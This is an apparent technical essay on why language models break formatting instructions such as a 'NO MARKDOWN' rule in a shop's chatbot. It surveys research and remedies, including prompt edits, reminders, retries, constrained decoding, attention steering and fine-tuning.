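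A developer can check whether two rules in a prompt conflict by testing each rule alone and then both together. Suppose the shop's assistant, given one rule at a time, follows "NO MARKDOWN" in 95% of answers and "Set out every return option separately" in 90%. If the rules don't interfere, about 0.95 × 0.90 = 86% of answers should follow both when they are combined. If only 65% do, the second rule is probably leading the model to write lists, and rewording it ("Give each return option its own sentence") may help more than emphasizing the first.

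### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers could use that reasoning to go through its rules, but it could also fill its context with thoughts about the content and lose track of the format. Research has found both effects.

The clearest evidence that reasoning can hurt comes from *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025). When told to think step by step before answering IFEval's prompts, all but one model complied less often. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning sometimes helped, for example with valid JSON. It hurt when the model concentrated on the content and overlooked a simple rule, or added an explanation that broke one. In a small Qwen model, attention to the words of the rule usually fell after reasoning, and it fell further in the cases where reasoning did harm. This fits attention dilution,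 although attention weights are a poor measure of influence.

Asking a model to think step by step also changes the prompt, so Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, instead switched the built-in thinking mode of the same models on and off. In five Qwen3 models, thinking lowered the share of IFEval prompts answered correctly by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of four Tencent Hunyuan models improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the fourth stayed level.

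These average changes are small because larger changes in both directions partly cancel out. In the Qwen3 models, 10% to 20% of prompts went from pass to fail or the reverse. Thinking helped with rules that need a count or a plan, such as a word limit or a minimum number of highlighted sections. It hurt with rules about exact form, such as using no commas, writing only in capitals or ending with a fixed phrase. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in those models is partly circular, but it also appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points on rules that need a count or a plan and fell by 5 to 10 points on rules about exact form.

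Much of the harm came from answer length. Across the Qwen3 models, compliance with the exact-form rules fell by 8.5 points, but only by about 2 when Senthil Kumar compared answers of similar length. Compliance with rules requiring JSON or an exact number of bullets showed no stable change. IFEval doesn't test a ban on Markdown, but if such a ban behaves like the ban on commas, thinking would slightly increase the shop's violations, mainly in longer answers.

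Reasoning seems to help more when the hard part is deciding which instruction applies. It roughly quadrupled GPT-5.4's score on ManyIH-Bench, the test with up to 12 ranks of instructions. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found a similar gain in translation. The prompt gave a word a special meaning, and one version included an instruction to ignore that meaning. With that instruction, GPT-5.5 still used the special meaning in 29% of cases without reasoning, but never with medium reasoning. Two Qwen3 models, however, did worse with thinking on. They used the special meaning in about 99% of all cases, including nearly all of those where they should have ignored it.

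*The Instruction Gap* (2026) compared models on business tasks and found that GPT-5 with medium reasoning broke far fewer instructions than two earlier reasoning models, o4-mini (812 violations) and DeepSeek R1 (1,061). It concluded that how well a model reasons matters more than whether it reasons at all. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to reasoning.

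In the study with up to twelve rules, telling three of the models to plan their answers first made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same token budget. A larger budget did help, even without a planning instruction. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of compliance with each rule that remained after another rule was added rose from 73% to 88%.

The shop's developer can settle the question for one model by running the same difficult questions with reasoning on and off, and checking each rule separately. An overall score could stay the same while the model follows "NO MARKDOWN" less often and the word limit more often. The output limit should leave room for both the reasoning and the answer, or the test will measure truncation instead.

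## Trained formatting habits and the limits of emphasis

If the shop's assistant still answers in bullets when no conflicting requests, earlier messages, hard questions or other rules are interfering, the likely cause is the model's formatting habit, the format it produces when nobody specifies one. Many developers respond by emphasizing the rule with more capitals or a "NEVER". Whether that helps depends on how strong the habit is and how the model responds to emphasis.

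### How training rewards lists and bold text

Much of the habit comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer that wins comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how far formatting alone decides the winner. They took answers with a given feature, such as bold text, and removed it, which gave 200 pairs of otherwise identical answers for each feature. A judge that ignores formatting would choose the formatted version half the time. These are the actual rates for GPT-4 Turbo and six open models that score or compare answers, with ties counted as half:

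| Judge | Chose bold | Chose list |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Zephyr, the only one that didn't prefer bold, learned from ratings that scored qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately, which probably reduced the influence of formatting on the ratings. Other researchers made OffsetBias by training FsfairX further to remove several biases. Formatting wasn't one of them, and OffsetBias prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

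People like lists too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 human comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Those answers also differed in content, so some may have been chosen for that instead. In a controlled test, a language model rewrote the same answers with and without lists, and the preference models chose the list 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, less than for length, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Many readers do prefer a list, at least on a screen that displays it properly, so the habit is not just an error in reward models. The shop's chat window is an exception, but the raters had no reason to consider it.

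A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on comparisons from which they had removed all answers with lists, and it chose lists 51% of the time. After they added at most 500 pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, it chose lists 77.5% of the time.

Training a language model against such a reward model strengthens the habit, because adding bold text is easier than improving the content. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used bold and lists often, and it used them more after further training, even when the reward model had learned from data without such formatting. The effect was larger when the language model kept generating new answers for the reward model to rank. One round of this on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as training on answers to 60,000 prompts that had been ranked in advance.

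The standard theory of this training explains why a small preference can become a strong habit. Training raises the reward score r but penalizes the model, with strength β, for departing from its starting point. For two answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, the best trade-off is

new odds of Markdown = old odds × e^(Δ/β), where Δ = r(Markdown) − r(plain)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially uses Markdown in 25% of answers (odds of 1 to 3), Δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. The odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, to about 2.5 to 1, so Markdown appears in 71% of answers. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

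*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models detect Markdown early in their computation. The study compared 500 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used Markdown, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into separate features. Most of the features that responded to Markdown were in layers 1 to 3. Switching off ten of them raised the accuracy of six reward models by an average of 7.3 percentage points on test questions where style and quality favor different answers. Only whoever trains the model can apply such a correction. The problem is still current, as *BiasReducer* (2026) also lists Markdown among the biases to remove from reward models.

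### What the directive has to overcome

A directive doesn't erase the habit. It makes Markdown less likely at each point where Markdown could appear, such as the start of a line. If h is the log-odds of Markdown at such a point without the directive, and the directive lowers them by d, then

P(Markdown) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h − d))

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would start a line with a bullet 80% of the time, so h = 1.4. Reducing that to 1% requires a directive with d = 6.0. If the points where a bullet could appear are independent, an answer with ten of them then has a 90% chance of containing no bullets. In a model that would use a bullet only 10% of the time, the same directive reduces the chance to 0.03% at each point, and 99.7% of answers contain no bullets. A developer who moves a prompt from the second model to the first will find bullets in about one answer in ten,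 although d is the same for both.

In practice, neither number is constant. A question about a four-step return raises h, and so does a bullet the model has already written. This is one reason a model can write two paragraphs in plain text and then switch to a list when it reaches the instructions for packing the parcel.

### When the habit is plain text

Models can also have a habit of avoiding formatting. Starting with the December 17, 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's reasoning models avoided Markdown in the API. In its documentation, OpenAI told developers who wanted Markdown to put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message.

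Willison writes in *OpenAI reasoning models* that o3-mini used "•" characters where he expected Markdown bullets, which he first thought was a bug. He had asked for a detailed README, a file that normally uses Markdown. When he added "Formatting re-enabled." to the start of the same prompt, he got hyphens, bold text and code formatting. He compared only one response from each prompt, but the difference was clear. Nikunj Handa of OpenAI replied that the company agreed the behavior was weird. He called it a temporary measure for the existing o-series models and promised that ordinary requests for Markdown or no Markdown would work again.

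After OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, a developer reported in the forum thread *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting* that both models still produced flat text with the phrase in place. Another participant had some success adding a section at the end of the system message, written with Markdown headings and bullets, to tell the model that the display required Markdown. A later poster thought the phrase had worked for a while and then stopped. These users gave no counts, and nobody from OpenAI confirmed their reports in the thread.

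The phrase "Formatting re-enabled" doesn't describe a format. Where it worked, it was presumably because OpenAI had trained the models to respond to those words, so a later model with different training could ignore them. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5, which has the same default, uses ordinary instructions instead. A developer who inherits a prompt that starts with "Formatting re-enabled" should test whether removing the phrase changes anything.

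The "•" bullets in Willison's first answer would also slip past the shop's checker, which looks for asterisks and hyphens.

### Capitals, "NEVER" and repetition

Capitals attract attention inside a model, but more attention can come with lower accuracy. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of test questions and their accompanying texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the words of the correct answer in capitals raised their share of attention by about two percentage points, and accuracy rose by 1.85 points if the rest of the text was in lowercase. Alternating capitals and small letters, as in "wRoNg", attracted even more attention, but accuracy fell by as much as 2.9 points.

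This experiment is weak support for writing "NO MARKDOWN" in capitals, because it capitalized answers rather than rules, and marking the correct answer may have worked as a hint. In the models that reason before answering, capitals had almost no effect on attention, and accuracy typically changed by less than half a point. Contrast also seems to matter, since attention to the answer rose by only about 1.2 points when the entire input was in capitals. If the shop's prompt puts ten rules in capitals, the capitals probably do little to make any one rule stand out.

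Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing "NEVER" in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave eleven models 100 short questions with an exact word limit and asked each question three times per wording. Replacing "Do not" with "Never" in "Do not use more or fewer than N words" barely changed compliance, which went from 39.0% of answers to 40.8%.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a whole paragraph of strict language made almost no difference to a model's score. They asked a small Qwen model to write a system prompt for following instructions precisely. The prompt it wrote told the model to obey "with absolute accuracy" and "Never deviate from the instructions", and warned that breaking any constraint would make the response invalid. With this prompt, the model scored 34.69% on the 294 questions of IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar format rules. That was one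 fewer correct answer than its baseline of 35.03%, which was apparently measured without any such prompt.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the prompt, rewarding versions that led to more correct answers. The best version scored 39.46%, answering 13 more questions correctly than the baseline. That gain could be partly due to chance, but the same method raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 24.49% to 31.97%. The improved prompts are at least as strict as the original, but they name more of the things the training questions asked for, such as hyphenated sentences, limits on capital letters and a fixed last word. This suggests that the added detail helped more than the strict tone, though the experiment didn't separate the two.

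When a user contradicts the system prompt, stricter wording helps some models and hardly affects others. Geng and colleagues got a larger gain in that setting by explicitly marking which text was the constraint. When the system prompt also stated its priorities, marking raised GPT-4o's obedience from 36.6% to 71.4%. Marking gives the model information that capitals don't, since capitals only add emphasis. Mittal's "IMPORTANT" heading seemed to work well, but the prompt also ended with a reminder and the task was simpler, so the heading may not explain the result.

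There is better evidence for repetition. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that, without reasoning, sending the entire prompt twice improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in none. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated words. Repetition probably helps because the model reads the second copy with the question already in its context. However, the tests measured correct answers, not compliance with a format.

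*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) reports that a second copy of an instruction removed 30.2% of the compliance failures that remained after the first, without changing overall accuracy. The first copy supplied most of the effect, and the benefit of further copies was smaller and depended on their position. If the shop's assistant breaks its rule in 10% of answers, an improvement of that size would reduce the rate to about 7%, which is useful but not enough to make an unreliable format dependable.

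### Saying what to do and what to avoid

A common piece of advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. Zhan and colleagues' main experiment lets us check this for word counts. All six of their wordings ask for the same thing:

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
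| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Two of the three best instructions contain a negation, so negative wording isn't the whole explanation. All three contain the phrase "exactly N words". In a follow-up with nine models, the short positive instruction reached 54.9%, but a longer positive one, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", reached only 36.7%, slightly above the worst "avoid" wording at 33.8%. Naming the desired result in a short, familiar phrase may matter more than positive wording, though the instructions differ in too many ways to be sure.

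Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause. Five people judged what the instructions required, and for each wording, at least 90% of their judgments were that it meant exactly N words.

The effect also depends on the kind of rule. When models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with positive wording to 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". Many answers left the word out entirely, as if the instruction had been not to use it. For JSON, the order was reversed, with compliance rising from 13.1% with positive wording to 16.1% with "do not" and 20.6% with "avoid". Almost all the failures were answers that a program couldn't parse. The check allowed nothing except the JSON, so even a Markdown code fence around it would have caused a failure, and the models' formatting habits may explain some of these low scores.

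None of this tests a ban such as "NO MARKDOWN". Zhan and colleagues reworded naturally positive requirements as negative ones, and they used no system prompt. In the experiments on many rules at once, real bans were among the rules that models followed best. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) points out that research has mostly neglected negative instructions, and reports that they suppress the unwanted output only partly, even when the model shows that it has understood them. The log-odds formula would predict a partial effect for any instruction, positive or negative, that opposes a strong habit.

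The shop's directive already includes a positive instruction, "ALWAYS answer in plain text", but "plain text" doesn't describe what an answer with four return options should look like. The model still has to choose a format for them, and the one it learned best is a list.

### Anthropic's advice on wording

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It recommends replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs", which is more specific than "plain text". It also recommends explaining the reason for an instruction. In its example, a ban on ellipses works better with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Given that explanation, a model can also avoid other symbols that the prompt doesn't list.

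Another suggestion is to write the prompt in the style of the desired output, since removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce Markdown in the answers. If the shop's two pages on deliveries and refunds are full of headings and bullets, each bullet is an example of the format that the first line forbids.

Following this advice, the developer might write: "Write in short paragraphs of full sentences, like a text message. Our chat window can't display formatting, so customers would see stray symbols such as asterisks and hash signs. If there are several options, describe each in its own sentence." The developer would write the rest of the prompt in plain paragraphs too.

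Anthropic also advises softening aggressive language in tool instructions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. A line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." could make them use the tool too often, and "Use this tool when..." is enough. Anthropic does not claim that capitals make a model break a formatting rule, and its own sample prompt for reducing Markdown contains both "DO NOT" and "NEVER".

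An instruction strong enough to overcome one model's formatting habit can be too strong for its successor. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models, and Anthropic warns that with this model, that sample can suppress structure the content needs.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The deleted text included strict rules, such as one against multi-line comments in code, which were wrong for some users and clashed with other instructions. Anthropic replaced them with a request to match the style of the surrounding code. It also dropped repeated instructions, which earlier models had sometimes needed.

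This is useful evidence that strict rules can remain in place after they stop being useful, but we can't infer much from it about a rule with no exceptions. Whether a comment is too long is a matter of judgment, and a newer model may judge it well, but a model can't work out from the conversation that the shop's chat window shows raw asterisks.

Anthropic publishes no compliance figures for this wording advice, and it tells developers to recheck a technique described for one model before using it on another. The shop can check the advice by adding the reason, the description of the format and the plain-text prompt one at a time.

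### Following the letter of a list rule

Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian documentation page, reproduces in English the system prompt for Claude Fable 5 in the company's apps. The prompt's section on lists and bullets calls for the minimum formatting needed for clarity. It allows lists only if someone asks for them or the content is so multifaceted that they are essential. Reports, technical documentation and explanations must have no bullets, numbered lists or excessive bold text unless the person asks for a list or ranking. Any bullet should be at least one or two sentences long, and refusals should never contain bullets.

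Parts of the prompt are hard to reconcile. An explanation of six tax rules may be multifaceted enough for the general rule to allow a list, but the rule for explanations forbids one. The prompt suggests writing lists within prose as "some things include: x, y, and z", which keeps the structure of a list and removes only the symbols.

In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why.

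He then compares the Fable 5 rules with a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 rules. The newer text allows lists when they improve clarity, not only when they are essential, and no longer bans them from reports and explanations. It adds that the model should always comply when someone asks for no bullets, headers or bold text. It also gives a reason for leaving formatting out of friendly or emotional chats, where it would make the tone too formal.

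Breunig's explanation is plausible, but he doesn't test it. The Fable 5 prompt did give a reason for one of its rules, which is that leaving bullets out of a refusal softens the blow. The clipped style could also come from training. Anthropic's app prompts don't apply to the API, so if Fable 5 writes the same way through the API without any rule about lists, the system prompt can't be the main cause. The model and the prompt both changed between the two versions, so it's hard to credit either one for any improvement.

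Breunig also found an instruction in the 5.1 prompt to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He reads it as a quick fix for a habit that Anthropic had failed to train out, or had noticed too late. If he is right, even the company that trains the model sometimes has to rely on an instruction to curb a trained habit.

The shop's checker can't detect a reply that drops the Markdown but still reads like a list. For example, "Three options. Post: free, five days. Courier: £4, next day. Store: free, instant." would pass because it contains no Markdown. It also keeps asterisks out of the chat window, which may be all the developer wanted. If the answers should also read well, the developer has to ask for that in the directive, and someone has to read a sample of them.

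## Ways to make the format hold

A formatting instruction can fail for several reasons, and each remedy addresses only some of them. Editing the prompt takes the least effort. Reminders, checks in code, changes to the model's computation and retraining take progressively more, so a developer should try them in roughly that order and measure compliance after each change.

### Edit the prompt

Editing the system prompt helps when its text causes the problem, for example when it contains a contradictory rule or too many other rules, describes the format vaguely, or has no instruction for when a customer wants something else.

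OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt, because the extra rules can add noise or make answers mechanical. It recommends saving words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for requirements without exceptions. "NO MARKDOWN" is such a requirement because the shop's chat window can't display Markdown, but "Always mention our loyalty program" probably isn't. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that a short instruction to be brief worked as well as a list of every unwanted habit, and that instructions written for earlier models can make answers worse. Neither company gives figures. The better evidence for cutting rules is that models follow each rule less often as the list grows.

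Copying text from these guides can add a new contradiction to the prompt. OpenAI's sample instruction for plain formatting tells the model to follow a user's formatting preferences "unless there is a strong reason not to". Anthropic's sample instruction against excessive Markdown allows lists when the user explicitly asks for one. Both suit a product that can display lists, but in the shop's prompt they would permit the tables that the directive forbids.

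The prompt should also specify what to do when a customer asks for a forbidden format. "If a customer asks for a table, give the same information in sentences" covers a specific case and gives the model a helpful way to respond. A general statement that the system prompt has priority is less effective, and it hardly affects models that give the system prompt little authority. Zeng and colleagues found a likely reason. When they added an emphatic sentence to the system message, the map of attention heads in which the user's rule outweighed the system's stayed almost the same.

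Finally, the prompt can include an example of a good answer. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, and recommends varied ones so that the model doesn't copy unintended features. If every example in the shop's prompt is three sentences long, the model may write three sentences when a question needs eight. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1へのプロンプト*, a Japanese version of its guide to that model, recommends an example with a request, a good response and a sentence explaining why the response is right. That example is meant to stop the model from copying source text without quotation marks, but the same structure could show a plain-text answer to a request for a table.

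### Repeat the directive close to the answer

A reminder helps when the instruction is far from the answer or when earlier answers have set a different pattern. It usually adds only a few percentage points, and in Leins and colleagues' long conversations no reminder fully stopped the drift.

The simplest method, which works with any model, is for the program to add a sentence such as "Please answer in plain sentences" to the end of each customer message. But the sentence then has only the customer's authority, and if the program saves it with the message, the history fills up with copies.

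Alternatively, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how a program using Anthropic's API can add a message with the role "system" after a customer's message. The model treats it as an instruction from the developer, which takes precedence over the user's instructions and earlier system messages, including the original system prompt. The reminder can therefore follow a customer's request for a table and still take precedence over it.

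Adding a message at the end also costs less than changing the original system prompt. With prompt caching, the API reuses its earlier processing of a prompt as long as the beginning is identical, byte for byte. If the system prompt changes, the API has to process everything after the change again. A message added at the end leaves the cached part intact.

An ordinary system message stays in the conversation. If a reminder should apply only to the next answer, the program can make it turn-scoped by setting the message's `clear_at` field to `next_user_message`. The API then shows the reminder to the model only until the next user message.

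Suppose a customer asks about delivery and then about returns. The first request contains the delivery question and a reminder. The second contains the delivery question, the old reminder, the assistant's answer, the returns question and a new reminder. The API hides the old reminder, so the model reads only the new one. The hidden copy adds no input tokens.

The program must still send the old reminder unchanged, because deleting it counts as editing an earlier message. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a program edits an earlier message and then sends back the model's reasoning from a later turn.

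Turn-scoped messages are in beta and need a special request header. They can also fail in less obvious ways:

- The result of a tool call counts as a user message. If the assistant looks up an order, the reminder disappears before the model writes its answer unless the program adds it again after the result.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message right after a tool result, because their training makes them suspicious of instructions hidden in such results.
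- Claude resists system messages that seem to work against the user. Anthropic recommends stating a fact instead of telling the model to ignore what the user said. The shop's reminder could be "The customer's chat window shows formatting symbols as raw characters."
- Some Claude models don't accept these messages. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* notes that an automatic switch to another model can pick one of them.

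Anthropic publishes no figures on how much these messages improve compliance with a format, so the developer has to measure the gain.

### Convert the answer or ask again

Code that runs after the model can fix a format regardless of why the model got it wrong. The shop could use a short program to delete the asterisks around bold text, remove hash signs from headings and turn each bullet into a separate line. Anthropic recommends the same approach for removing an occasional unwanted introduction. The shop could also change the chat window to render Markdown, which would make the directive unnecessary.

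A program that converts the model's formatting changes the symbols but not the writing. A bulleted list becomes a series of fragments, and a table with four columns may become unreadable. The program might also delete an asterisk that the customer asked about. If answers appear on the screen as the model writes them, the program has to hold back text that might be half of a marker.

Converting the copy of each answer in the conversation history could also keep the model from imitating its own Markdown. However, Anthropic tells developers who use Claude Fable 5.1 to return each answer exactly as the API sent it, so with that model the program should convert only the copy that the customer sees.

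Another option is to check the answer and, if it fails, ask the model for a new one. If the model complies with probability p each time, independently, then after r retries

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ⁺¹

If a response follows the format with probability p = 0.90 and failures are independent, one retry raises compliance to 1 − 0.10² = 99%. Failures may not be independent, because a customer who asks for a table may get one on every retry.

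Suppose half the failures come from requests that always fail. These make up 5% of all requests. The other 95% account for the remaining five failures in every hundred, so each of them fails with probability 5/95, or about 5.3%. Compliance after r retries is

P(success) = 0.95 × (1 − 0.053ʳ⁺¹)

| Retries | Independent failures | Half from requests that always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
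| 1 | 99% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 95.0% |

In the last column, no number of identical retries can raise compliance above 95%. The developer can tell which case is closer to reality by recording the share of second attempts that pass. It would be 90% if failures were independent, but only about 47% in the case in the last column.

If a request keeps failing, the retry has to change something, for example by adding "The previous draft contained asterisks. Write in full sentences." to the prompt. It's worth testing this with and without the failed draft in the prompt, since the draft is itself an example of Markdown. If the second attempt also fails, the program can convert the output instead.

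Retries also take time. At 90% compliance, one answer in ten needs a second call, and the customer can't see any of the answer until the check finishes. False alarms make this worse, because a correct answer about the asterisks on a receipt would fail every time.

### Restrict which tokens the model can produce

Constrained decoding prevents a violation while the model is writing. The developer supplies a grammar or a schema, which is a formal description of the allowed output. At each step, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking it and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they add up to one again:

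new P(token) = P(token) / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other

Suppose a field may contain only "post" or "courier". The model gives "post" a probability of 0.5, "courier" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.2 combined. Z is the sum of the two allowed probabilities, 0.8, and dividing by it gives new probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. If the output must start with an opening brace, that token gets a probability of 1, even if "Sure" was originally the most likely token.

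Constrained decoding guarantees the form, but researchers disagree about its effect on the content. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which strict constraints lowered performance by 10% to 30%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how this could happen in models with fewer than three billion parameters. A small model may need to write down intermediate steps, and a schema can force those steps into fields designed for software. The model may then produce a "wrong answer, valid schema", which a format checker would pass.

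*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) argues that masking tokens is not the cause. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, constrained decoding divides the probability of the correct answer by Z at each step. Z is never above 1, so the probability can't fall as long as the grammar allows that answer. For example, with Z values of 0.8 and 0.9, a probability of 0.54 rises to 0.54 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.75.

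They tested this with open models on tasks such as joining the last letters of four names. In one setup, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In the other, it reasoned in ordinary text and a second, larger model put the answer into JSON. These are some of the accuracy figures:

| Model | Reasoning in JSON, constrained | Free reasoning, then unconstrained JSON | Free reasoning, then constrained JSON |
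|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.4% | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.0% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

When models reasoned freely both with and without constraints, the constraints improved accuracy slightly in every row. Reasoning inside JSON made results much worse for three of the four models but helped Qwen3-8B. Much of the gain from constraints came from rules about valid answers, such as requiring exactly four letters, rather than from the JSON format alone. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure, so part of the gain reflects easier extraction.

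Their proof doesn't cover a schema that changes the reasoning, so it's compatible with the damage described in *The Constraint Tax*. A sensible precaution is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. Using a second model for the final answer nearly doubled the token count, while switching to constrained output within the same response added fewer than 15 tokens. When a program needs structure from the first token, as in a tool call, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* suggests having the model write a draft first.

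Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes constrained decoding in a commercial API. The API turns the developer's schema into a grammar, caches that grammar for 24 hours after its last use, and adds a system prompt that explains the format to the model. The output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens. When a schema lists permitted values, the model may return one with different capitalization. The API doesn't enforce a maximum text length, so the developer's code has to check length separately.

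A schema also controls only what it describes. If the shop requires JSON with one text field called "answer", the text in that field can still contain Markdown. A better schema would have separate fields for each delivery option's name, price and number of days, and the shop's code would turn them into sentences. That works for standard questions about delivery but would be awkward for replying to a complaint.

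If the shop runs the model on its own machines, it could instead mask every token that contains an asterisk or a hash sign. Constrained decoding works on plain text as well as JSON. But the model might still write a list using "•" or numbers, so the developer would have to anticipate each substitute.

### Steer an open-weight model

Developers who can access a model's internal computation can strengthen the directive directly. Zeng and colleagues do this with V-Steer, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system prompt in the conflicts described earlier. It works as follows:

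1. The developer marks the system's rule ("use plain text") and the user's opposing rule ("give me a table").
2. The model processes the prompt once. The software stores the keys and values of every token, as it normally does, and notes the most likely first token of the answer.
3. For each attention head, the software calculates how much each rule raises the score of that token. A rule's contribution depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors.
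4. It selects the heads in which the user's rule contributes more than the system's.
5. In those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system's rule by 3.5 and those of the user's rule by 0.25.
6. The model writes its answer using the altered values.

An attention head's output is a sum of values multiplied by their attention weights, so multiplying a value has the same effect on that sum as multiplying its weight. If a head gives the system's rule a weight of 0.1 and the user's rule 0.4, multiplying their values by 3.5 and 0.25 makes the effective weights 0.35 and 0.10.

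These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on IHEval's formatting rules, where "reference" again means that the rule and the request share one message:

| Condition | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Conflict | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Conflict, with the hierarchy stated in the prompt | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| Conflict, with V-Steer | 77.1% | 64.5% |

V-Steer thus recovered nearly all the lost compliance in single-turn conversations and about three-quarters of it in longer ones. On the short conflicts from Geng and colleagues' test, compliance was 83.5% when steering the selected heads, 58.6% when steering a random half of all heads, and 5.4% when steering only the unselected heads. Steering every head worked about as well as steering the selected ones, but it raised the share of repetitive, broken answers from 0.02% to 0.29%.

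Earlier methods changed the attention weights instead of the values. PASTA, which Qingru Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, multiplies the weights of chosen tokens and rescales all the weights so that they still add up to one. Increasing attention to one passage therefore slightly reduces attention to every other passage. Split-softmax, discussed earlier, also moves attention to the system prompt.

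Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with a version of PASTA. The PASTA version reached 58% to 79% compliance on Geng and colleagues' conflicts, below V-Steer in every setting, and took 2.4 times as long per token as the unmodified model. It was slow because PASTA has to change the attention weights, and standard software computes attention quickly by never storing the full table of them. V-Steer alters the stored values once and added about 1% to the time per token. The comparison is only a partial test of PASTA, because the original method chooses heads by trying each one on sample tasks, while Zeng and colleagues used their own selection or steered every head.

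V-Steer's main weakness for the shop is that someone has to mark the conflicting passages. If the customer only asks how to return a parcel, there is no opposing rule to weaken. A simpler version strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, including the question. This lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weakening the user message by a quarter instead of three-quarters kept the score at 64.2% and still raised compliance on the short conflicts from 6.8% to 60.6%. An automatic method for finding the opposing passages reached only 34.2% compliance on the same conflicts, compared with 82.9% for the simpler version at full strength.

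### Retrain or replace the model

Fine-tuning can change both a model's formatting habit and how it ranks instructions. The shop could collect customer questions and prepare an answer to each in both plain text and Markdown. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model on the plain-text answers alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) would use the pairs to make the plain-text version more likely relative to the Markdown one, without a separate reward model.

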